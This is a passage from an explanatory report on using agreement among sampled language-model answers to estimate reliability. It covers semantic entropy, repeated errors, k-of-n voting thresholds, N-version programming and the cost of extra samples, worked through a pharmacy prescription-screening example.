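Agreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones well above chance in every subject, though its score ranged from 0.90 on competition mathematics to 0.67 on law. Averaging agreement with the stated confidence of the samples that voted for the winner worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. One likely reason is that two votes can only show 50% or 100% agreement, which leaves many ties for stated confidence to break. A developer who wants a better warning signal should therefore ask the model for a confidence figure before paying for more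 samples.

### How often high agreement is wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found much weaker results in an analysis of 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course ran the models on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They took 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. These are the results for GPQA:

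| Model | Average agreement | Majority wrong, all results | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt | 79% | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 52% | 77% | 48% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% over all its results, so requiring that much agreement would have barely reduced error. The same requirement helped more with GPT-4.1 mini, cutting its error rate from 48% to 36%. Bahuguna also found a difference between two small models. When at least 75% of samples agreed, Qwen's answer was right 52.5% of the time, well above its average, but Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time.

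Ding also calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and rises as correct answers cluster among those with the most agreement. Over twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. These figures understate the relationship because each answer is scored only as right or wrong. If half the answers are right and no agreement scores tie, even a perfect ranking gives a correlation of just 0.87. By a rough conversion that ignores ties, 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.6 and 0.59 to about 0.85.

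Agreement was most informative where it varied widely. On AIME, where average agreement was between 39% and 61%, the correlation was 0.47 to 0.59 for the two smaller models. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's agreement was bunched near 100%, and the correlation was 0.20. A score that barely varies can't separate right answers from wrong ones. But variation alone isn't enough. GPT-4.1's agreement on AIME averaged 46%, and the correlation was still only 0.31.

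Ding's option-shuffling test found that part of the agreement came from the position of the options. The same answer won in every order on only 35% of the 48 GPQA questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models picked option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, instead of the expected 25%. Agreement across several orders is therefore better evidence of certainty than agreement in a single order.

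A smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed the most, at 94% on average, but its majority answer was right on only 58% of the questions, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When at least 80% of samples agreed, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. Both models' accuracies are well below the 84.6% that the best model in Chen's tests of panels scored on GPQA Diamond, so the questions in this check may have been unusually hard, or the prompts unhelpful. Ding also found that a minority of the GPQA questions seemed ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key, which inflates the number of confident errors.

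The main data have other weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions, using 48 questions and 20 samples for each. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more often than mini's, 89% against 82%, although both models were right 48% of the time. The correlation was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, a difference that chance could explain. The evidence for overconfidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that the larger model's agreement is less informative. The main study also covered only one family of models, none of them trained for extended reasoning, which may be why Del and colleagues got better results.

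Even weak agreement can help decide when to stop sampling. In a simulation on Ding's data, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. Sending low-agreement questions to the more expensive GPT-4.1 lowered accuracy, because it was no more accurate than mini. That policy got at most 36% of answers right, compared with 40% when mini answered every question.

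### Semantic entropy: agreement in meaning

Counting votes is simple when the answers are letters or numbers. In free text, "the antibiotic raises the risk of bleeding" and "bleeding becomes more likely" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this as follows:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
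2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each logically implies the other, which a second language model checks.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, use each group's share of the answers instead.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), with the sum running over all groups c.

The entropy is zero if every answer means the same and rises as the answers spread across different meanings. Suppose five of the pharmacy's eight answers say, in different words, that the antibiotic raises the risk of bleeding, two say it has no effect, and one says it weakens the blood thinner. The shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.90. Treating all eight wordings as different answers would give 2.08, the highest possible value for eight samples, and greatly overstate the doubt.

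Grouping answers by meaning requires judgment. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the software counted two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful. But in a pharmacy, "5 mg" and "5 mg twice a day" must stay separate.

Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The models are all now old. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered G12D. The researchers say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

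### The split behind the winner

A majority vote can hide three kinds of uncertainty: the votes may be split, the question may be one on which competent people would disagree, or the model may not know the answer even though all its samples agree.

Software that reports only the winning answer hides how the votes split. The pharmacist reads "no dangerous interaction" whether the vote was 5 to 3 or 8 to 0. This loss of information is the easiest to fix, because the software already has the counts.

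Agreement doesn't show how the minority votes are split. Votes of 5–3 and 5–1–1–1 both have 62.5% agreement. Semantic entropy is higher for the scattered vote (1.07, against 0.66 for the 5–3 vote), indicating more uncertainty. But a pharmacist may worry more about the 5–3 vote if all three minority answers warn of the same bleed than about three unrelated objections. A single confidence figure can't show this, so the pharmacist needs to see the minority's answers as well as their number.

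### Questions on which competent people disagree

A model's sampled answers can all agree even when the question leaves out facts that the answer depends on. For example, "Is it safe to take this antibiotic with a blood thinner?" leaves out the dose, the length of the course and whether anyone will monitor the patient's blood. Of ten pharmacists, five might say yes because they assume regular blood tests, and five might say no. If a model assumes regular blood tests every time, all eight of its sampled answers will be yes.

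Researchers need people's answers to measure this kind of uncertainty. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) calculates the entropy of the labels that human annotators gave the same item. The pharmacists' even split would have an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two answers, while the model's eight identical votes have an entropy of zero.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, on five models. The researchers wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that lacked the details needed to answer it. They scored each measure on a scale where 0 meant discarding answers at random and 1 meant discarding the worst answers first. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with a single right answer, 0.429 on those with several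 acceptable answers, and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and incomplete questions. On average, every measure did worse on the other two sets than on the single-answer questions.

The two problems distort agreement in opposite directions. When a question had several good answers, the samples spread across them, so right answers looked doubtful. When a question lacked details, the models almost never asked for them. They settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, with lower uncertainty scores than for wrong answers to clear questions. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) raises the same concern about vague questions in medicine.

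A question can have several good answers. Tomov and colleagues give the example of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and other drugs are all plausible. If a model names metformin in half of its samples and a sulfonylurea in the other half, the split may reflect a real choice between treatments, or the model may be guessing. They prove that no formula based only on the model's answer probabilities can tell these cases apart.

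In experiments by Tomov and colleagues, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on questions with one answer, on a scale like AUROC, and between 0.52 and 0.67 on questions with several. The lower range probably overstates how badly semantic entropy fails on questions with several answers, because the experiments took the true probability of each answer from how often Wikipedia mentions the relevant fact and counted any departure from those proportions as error. One question asks for a component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen). A model that always answered "heat" would be right every time and still get a poor score. *Why Don't You Know?* accepts any valid answer and reports a smaller decline. Its result is the better guide for a pharmacy that needs one suitable drug.

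*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that adding a separate signal for question ambiguity to an uncertainty score makes errors easier to predict. However, the method needs training questions that people have already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

### Ignorance that produces no disagreement

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. They took the model's answer at temperature zero and 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 outputs meant the same thing. They then tested how well various methods could distinguish right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied.

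For Llama 3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. Across four models and two sets of questions, the ranges were 0.82 to 0.92 and 0.36 to 0.54. The low scores on repeated errors follow almost directly from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors with no variation in meaning, which is what semantic entropy measures, so it rates them as at least as certain as the right answers, some of which do vary.

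They also counted both types of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated errors, which agreement can't reveal, therefore make up a greater share of the larger models' errors.

Training may also make answers more uniform. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, and this rose to 79% under another method of grouping. Questions with uniform answers all get the same agreement score, so agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones among them (AUROC 0.5). In a comparison using Qwen3-14B, the original model gave uniform answers to 1% of questions, while the version trained to follow instructions and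 suit people's preferences did so on 28.5%. In other families of trained models, the share ranged from 0.5% to 5.5%. Post-training can therefore make agreement useless on many questions, but the effect varies widely between model families.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty measures for language models only sort a model's outputs into clusters, which shows whether the outputs are consistent, not whether they are true. Detecting an error that the model repeats requires information from another source.

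A model's internal activity can help show whether an answer is right. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained simple classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers a model computes while reading them. On questions about common misconceptions, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94 across four models, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy. On three ordinary question sets, asking a Qwen model whether an answer was true worked about as well as reading its internal activity. The classifiers also needed training on similar questions, as those trained only on misconceptions scored 0.39 to 0.66 on other subjects.

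A second model can also help detect repeated errors. Tan and colleagues had another model read each answer, trained a classifier on that model's internal activity, and combined its score with the original model's. For Llama 3.1-8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.10 across all tests, including those on a different question set from the one used in training. Much of the gain may come from using a stronger model as the checker. When Llama 3.1-70B checked the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Llama's signals alone gave an AUROC of 0.874, and adding Qwen's raised it only to 0.879.

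The method works because models don't repeat all the same errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Kim and colleagues found a large overlap between models' errors, but they measured it differently. They looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% counts all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model got right. *Uncovering Confident Failures* uses a simpler form of the same idea, adding disagreement between a few models of similar size to the uncertainty score. Neither method can catch an error that all the models share.

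### What to report besides the winner

The most useful addition is a record of how often the majority has been right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that agreement without an answer key can't show how often the model's most common answer is wrong, but this can be measured directly on cases with known answers. The pharmacy could run the vote on prescriptions that pharmacists have already checked and record how often the majority was right at each level of agreement. It would then display that frequency instead of the share of votes.

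For the blood thinner and the antibiotic, the screen might show:

- **Answer:** no dangerous interaction, by 5 votes to 3.
- **Minority answer:** all three other votes warn of bleeding.
- **Track record:** on 40 past prescriptions with the same split, the majority was right 28 times.
- **Other checks:** the answer changed when the software reordered the patient's notes, and one of two other models disagreed.
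- **Missing information:** the record doesn't give the patient's kidney function.

Each line calls for a different response. The pharmacist can look into the warning about bleeding or order a kidney test, but wouldn't know to do either from "62.5% confident" alone. *Why Don't You Know?* similarly recommends that systems report why they are uncertain as well as how much, because a reference source can fill a gap in knowledge, while an unclear question needs clarification.

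A track record of 28 right out of 40 could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere between 55% and 82%, so the screen should show the number of cases as well as the percentage. It should also treat warnings and clearances separately, since a majority that is usually right about harmless combinations may be much less reliable about dangerous ones. The record applies only to the model, prompt and settings that produced it, so the pharmacy has to measure again if the provider updates the model.

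## How many votes should a risky decision require?

A pharmacy that asks several models whether to release a prescription can make two mistakes. It can release a dangerous prescription (a false acceptance) or hold back a harmless one (a false rejection). Under a k-of-n rule, the pharmacy releases a prescription only if at least k of n models approve it. With five models, it could require anything from one approval to all five, and a simple majority would be three. Raising k makes false acceptances less likely but false rejections more likely. The best k depends on how common dangerous prescriptions are and how much more harm one mistake does than the other.

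### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

These rules come from economics. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways an organisation can screen projects: a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, and a polyarchy, where one approval from anyone is enough. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible, but they were studying economic systems, where rejecting a good project can be as costly as backing a bad one.

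*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) covers the voting rules between requiring one approval and requiring unanimity. It proves that simple majority is best if members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one and a random project would break even on average. If a random project would lose money and members approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones, the committee should require more than a majority. The required number of approvals should rise as the committee grows, but by less than one per added member.

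### An example with five voters

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply this economic model to panels of language models. One of their examples has five voters who each approve 80% of good cases and 25% of bad ones. For the pharmacy, a good case is a harmless prescription. The expected loss of a rule is

loss = (share of good cases rejected) + κ × (share of bad cases accepted).

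The weight κ is the number of bad cases per good case, multiplied by the harm of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection. If the five votes are independent, the binomial formula behind the jury theorem gives these results:

| Approvals required | Good cases rejected | Bad cases accepted | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 76.3% | 0.763 | 3.051 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 36.7% | 0.374 | 1.475 |
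| 3 | 5.8% | 10.4% | **0.161** | 0.472 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.278 | **0.325** |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.673 | 0.676 |

With equal weights, a simple majority of three has the lowest loss. If false acceptances weigh four times as much, four approvals are better.

Raising the requirement from three approvals to four affects only the cases that get exactly three. These make up 20.5% of good cases and 8.8% of bad ones, so the stricter rule is worthwhile when κ is above 20.5/8.8, or about 2.3. By the same reasoning, requiring all five is worthwhile only when κ is above 28.

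If one prescription in 50 is dangerous, there are 49 harmless ones for each dangerous one, so a κ of 1 means that releasing a dangerous prescription does 49 times as much harm as holding back a harmless one. A κ of 4 means 196 times as much. Per 1,000 prescriptions, requiring four approvals instead of three would stop about two more dangerous ones and hold back about 200 more harmless ones. A pharmacy that wanted to make as few errors as possible would treat both mistakes as equally harmful, so κ would be about 0.02, and its best rule would be to release a prescription with only two approvals out of five.

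The same trade-off appears in real votes. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify speakers in recordings of council meetings as officials or members of the public. The model classified each speaker in three ways, with different example clips or surrounding speakers as context. The table applies three rules to the model's votes on 1,761 speakers whom people had already labelled, and counts "member of the public" as approval.

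| Rule | Officials wrongly accepted | Members of the public missed |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two votes | 132 | 122 |
| Two of three votes | 63 | 154 |
| Both of two votes | 34 | 241 |

The majority made the fewest errors overall, but requiring both votes roughly halved the number of false acceptances.

### Choosing thresholds for 28 real models

Li and Hai also tested how much a better threshold helps when models make the same mistakes. They used 20 open models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters and eight models accessed through online services, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model had to approve or reject 1,557 cases with known answers, drawn from four tasks:

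- deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim (400 cases)
- checking worked solutions to mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error (400)
- checking short programs, 157 of them with a deliberate bug (357)
- telling true answers from common misconceptions (400)

Every model judged every case once at a temperature of zero and three times at 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes.

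Samples from the same model were almost identical, with a median latent correlation, the measure that sets the error floor, of 1.00. A majority vote of three samples lowered the loss by only 0.001 on average. The latent correlation between open models from different families averaged 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but Li and Hai found no clear difference between same-family and different-family pairs after adjusting for ability and task.

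A correlation of this size can change the best threshold. If the five voters in the example have a latent correlation of 0.6 on both good and bad cases, the results for the three strictest rules become:

| Approvals required | Good cases rejected | Bad cases accepted | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.0% | 21.2% | **0.372** | 1.010 |
| 4 | 26.7% | 12.3% | 0.390 | 0.759 |
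| 5 | 45.0% | 5.4% | 0.504 | **0.666** |

When κ is 4, the best rule is now unanimity. Requiring four approvals now lets through nearly eight times as many bad cases as it did with independent votes. Unanimity also rejects fewer good cases than before, because correlated voters are more likely to all approve a good case. A simple majority would do slightly worse than rejecting every case, which has a loss of 1.

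Li and Hai tested whether such calculations help with real votes. They estimated each model's approval rates and correlations on half of the cases and measured losses on the other half. The committees had three to nine votes, and κ ranged from 0.25 to 4.

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected loss, assuming independent votes | 52.50 |
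| Lowest expected loss, using measured correlations | 50.77 |

The full method's loss was 15.7% lower than that of simple majority (95% confidence interval 13.4% to 16.8%). About 82% of the improvement came from considering how serious each type of error is, and the rest from modelling the correlations. Including the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but neighbouring thresholds often have similar losses. In the correlated example with κ = 1, for instance, requiring three approvals gives a similar loss to requiring four. A pharmacy with limited time for testing should therefore start by measuring how often its models approve harmless and dangerous prescriptions.

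The gain also depended on having different models. For committees of three samples from one model, the full method lowered the loss by only 2.0%, compared with 19.9% for the other committees. If the samples always agree, every threshold gives the same decision.

Even the best method had a high loss. Accepting every case when κ was below 1 and rejecting every case otherwise, without using the votes, would have scored 75 on the same scale. Many of the small models performed close to chance on the mathematics and programming tasks. The models also gave one-word verdicts with reasoning turned off, which probably made repeated samples more alike. When five of them reasoned about the factual claims before answering, the correlation between samples of the same model fell from 1.00 to about 0.80.

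### When unanimous approval is weak evidence

Five independent voters unanimously approve 32.8% of good cases and 0.1% of bad ones, so unanimous approval multiplies the odds that a case is good by about 336. With a latent correlation of 0.6, they unanimously approve 55.0% of good cases and 5.4% of bad ones, so unanimity multiplies the odds by only about 10. In that case, someone who assumed independence would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence from five approvals.

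A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a vote with one dissent. Li and Hai show that this can happen when votes are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. In their example with nine voters, eight approvals are stronger evidence than nine that a case is good.

Suppose a few patients' records omit the blood thinner they take. For those patients, every model would approve the antibiotic, however dangerous the combination. A 9–0 vote might come from one of these records, but an 8–1 vote in which the dissenting output includes a warning about the blood thinner shows that the record lists it.

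*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the same effect in police line-ups. In its model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But one line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, three matching identifications make guilt about 94% likely. Ten make it only about 59% likely, because ten fallible witnesses would hardly ever agree unless the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant in a capital case if the judges voted unanimously to convict.

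A k-of-n rule can't account for this reversal, because any such rule that accepts eight approvals also accepts nine. The reversal is probably uncommon for the models that Li and Hai tested, because the models' average correlations on good and bad cases were nearly equal. When the two correlations are equal and the voters are equally accurate, each extra approval strengthens the evidence, though by less than it would if the votes were independent.

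### Two-out-of-three voting in engineering

Engineers use similar rules to keep a system working when a part fails. With triple redundancy, three components do the same job and the system uses the output that at least two of them give. If each component fails once in 1,000 uses, independently of the others, at least two fail together about three times in a million uses.

N-version programming applies this idea to software. Separate teams write the same program, and the system uses the output that most of the versions produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and explains that interest was largely limited to safety-critical systems because writing every program several times is expensive.

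The method is as reliable as promised only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each passed 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

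Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed so far affected programs from both universities, so separating the teams hadn't prevented them. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce such faults.

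Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one short program, and they concluded that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common shared mistake was calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

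A two-out-of-three vote still cut failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, averaged over every possible group of three programs. However, more than half of the individual failures came from one bad program, which two good ones can easily outvote. Voting did little to correct mistakes the programs shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 tests.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. A majority vote over five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the vote produced less than 30% of the possible gain.

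Some engineered systems require unanimity instead. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs' outputs differed. This works because stopping a train is usually safe. Withholding a prescription can be dangerous if the patient has a serious infection, so a pharmacy that requires unanimity also needs someone who can quickly review split votes.

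## What does voting cost?

Asking a model the same question n times costs about n times as much as asking once. Providers charge by the token, with one price for input (the prompt) and a higher price for output. If each sample has I input tokens and O output tokens, n samples cost

n × (I × input price + O × output price).

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose the pharmacy sends 5,000 tokens of patient record and instructions, and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The input and the output cost 2 cents each, so one sample costs 4 cents. That is little for a decision about a patient's safety, so whether to add votes depends mainly on how many errors they remove and what else the money could buy.

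### Tokens, money and delay

Long chains of reasoning raise the price because providers charge for them at the output rate, even when the user sees only a short reply. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, measured this with models that graded students' explanations in mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a 50-token reply at both its minimal and medium reasoning settings. At medium, it also produced an average of 716 reasoning tokens, which raised the cost of 1,000 calls from $0.67 to $2.81. Voting multiplies this increase by the number of samples. If the pharmacy's model wrote 10,000 tokens per sample instead of 1,000, 16 votes on one prescription would cost $3.52 instead of $0.64.

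Repeating the prompt can be cheap. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input price to store a prompt for five minutes, and 5% of the normal price each time a later call reuses it. The 16 votes would then cost 36 cents instead of 64. The output isn't discounted, because the model has to write every chain separately.

Sending all the calls at once saves time but not money. The vote takes about as long as the slowest call, rather than all the calls combined, and the provider charges for the same tokens either way. Running calls in parallel also does little to reduce energy use, which depends on the amount of computation. A larger vote is usually slower even in parallel, because it is more likely to include a slow call. If one call in 20 takes unusually long, a vote of 16 has a 56% chance of including at least one.

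Buyers can also pay less by accepting a delay. Anthropic's and OpenAI's *Pricing* pages both list half price for batches of requests that can wait, and double the price for a fast mode on some models. The pharmacy could use batches to review repeat prescriptions overnight, but not to check one for a patient waiting at the counter.

### The price of one more correct decision

Suppose that out of 1,000 prescriptions, the model is right in 95% of its samples on 850, in 60% on 100, and in 5% on the remaining 50. These accuracies are invented for illustration, while the prices are those of Opus 5.5 without discounts. If the software breaks ties at random, the binomial formula gives these averages:

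| Votes per prescription | Total cost | Correct decisions | Cost of each additional correct decision, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 870.0 | |
| 5 | $200 | 917.3 | $3.38 |
| 16 | $640 | 928.7 | about $39 |
| 64 | $2,560 | 944.6 | about $120 |

Five votes are good value because they remove nearly all of the occasional errors on the 850 easy prescriptions. Almost all the gains from further votes come from the 100 harder ones. The last 50 stay wrong however many votes are taken, so the number correct cannot exceed 950.

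The cost of each correct decision added by the later votes depends heavily on the model's accuracy on the hard cases. If the model were right in 50% of its samples on those 100 prescriptions instead of 60%, going from 5 votes to 16 would add about one correct decision for $440.

A cost of $120 is low for catching a dangerous drug interaction, but high if it only saves the pharmacist a phone call about a harmless prescription.

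### Where the gains flatten

Wang and colleagues took 40 samples per question in 2022, when models made many more mistakes on their test questions. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested voting with two Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, taking 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and used about 20 times as many tokens. Loo tested this model on only 250 questions, so the gain is one question.

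On MATH-500, Flash-Lite improved up to about 10 samples and got slightly worse beyond 15. Loo attributes the decline to noise from the added samples, but a small decline on so few questions could also be due to chance. A second model read the samples and chose the final answer, so the experiment didn't test simple vote counting.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98% of the MATH-500 problems correctly with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Each additional correct answer took about 167 extra samples when going from one sample to three, and 3,000 when going from three to 15. Loo considers a gain of less than two points hard to justify at such a cost. For a high-stakes decision, though, the proportional drop in errors matters more than the percentage-point gain in accuracy. Using 15 samples instead of one cut the error rate from 2% to 0.4%, and preventing four out of five errors could easily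 be worth paying 15 times as much when a single sample is inexpensive.

In 2026, Frohn found even smaller gains with newer models. Three versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash made a total of 2,100 judgments about whether students' explanations met particular criteria. Frohn measured their agreement with the majority view of three human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Seven votes raised kappa by at most 0.02 over a single call, and the effect on accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Repeated calls to the same model nearly always gave the same judgment, so voting could correct few errors.

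These models ran with little or no reasoning because the GPT-5.4 models allow temperature changes only when reasoning is off. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased kappa for a single call to GPT-5.4 Nano from 0.564 to 0.750, at no extra cost per token. This was a far larger gain than any vote produced.

### Other ways to spend the same tokens

Many methods improve a model's answers partly by making it write more, so a fair comparison gives voting the same number of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) made this comparison for seven methods, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. It counted generated tokens rather than elapsed time, which depends on the hardware and on how many calls run at once.

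In self-refinement, the model criticizes its own answer and rewrites it. Three rounds take seven calls, including the first answer. With the largest model, self-refinement was 3.6 points less accurate on GSM8K and 6.3 points less accurate on MATH-500 than a vote that used the same amount of compute. Across 36 comparisons, no method reliably beat voting, and in ten the other method was reliably worse. The tests could typically detect only differences of at least five or six points, so other methods could still have a smaller advantage over voting.

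Mirzaei also compared two ways of choosing an answer from the same samples. The 3-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each MATH-500 problem. When the model picked the best solution itself, it was right 52.0% of the time, while the most common answer was right 69.3% of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, voting was ahead by only one or two points, which could be chance.

Another method, Reflexion, has the model retry only when it labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labeled all its answers correct, so it never retried. A hospital that pays for a self-check like this should record how often it triggers a retry.

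These results come from small models without tools. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) reports that Reflexion was the most accurate method in tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a tool-using agent. Tools may explain the difference, since a search result gives the model new evidence to use when it revises its answer. The method with the highest accuracy overall also may not be the most accurate for a given number of tokens.

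Debate adds the cost of reading. If eight copies of a model each read the other seven answers, one round involves 56 readings. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study what happens when reading and reasoning must fit within one token limit. With a limit of W tokens, a question of q tokens, a fixed overhead of c, and messages of m tokens from each of n − 1 other copies, the room left for reasoning is

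g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m.

If a model has a limit of 4,000 tokens and the question and overhead take 500, it has 3,500 left for reasoning when it votes without debating. In a debate among eight copies, each copy must also fit in messages from the other seven, at 400 tokens each, which leaves 700 for reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues compared voting with debate at 980 combinations of model, task, group size and token limit, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting was at least as accurate as debate in 93% of them and significantly more accurate in 57%, while debate was significantly more accurate in 0.5%. Voting's average lead was 42 points at a limit of 1,200 tokens and less than one point at 6,000. Crowding should therefore be less of a problem for current models with large limits, but debate still requires them to process more text. In these experiments, it used up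 to 49 times as many input tokens as voting and up to 11 times as many output tokens.

A more elaborate approach compares the reasoning behind the answers. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, took three samples from each of four open models. Their software splits each chain of reasoning into steps, merges equivalent steps from different chains into a graph, and favors the answer whose supporting steps appear most often. This method answered 69.4% of questions about law, medicine, science and logic correctly, compared with 69.0% for a plain vote over the same 12 samples. It used 65,100 tokens per question, 4.1 times as many as the vote.

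Over 4,857 trials, the graph method corrected 110 of the vote's errors and introduced 91 new ones, a net gain of 19. Each net correction took about 12.6 million extra tokens. The test didn't run the plain vote with as many tokens, so it doesn't show whether voting over about 50 samples would have done better than voting over 12.

### Is one call to a stronger model a better purchase?

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* prices the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5.5. If both models use the same number of tokens, one Fable call on a prescription costs 8 cents and five Opus votes cost 20 cents. In the example above, the majority of five votes was right on 91.7% of prescriptions, so a single Fable call would be a better buy if it were right at least as often. A stronger model might also be right on some of the 50 prescriptions where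 the votes were consistently wrong, which extra votes can't fix.

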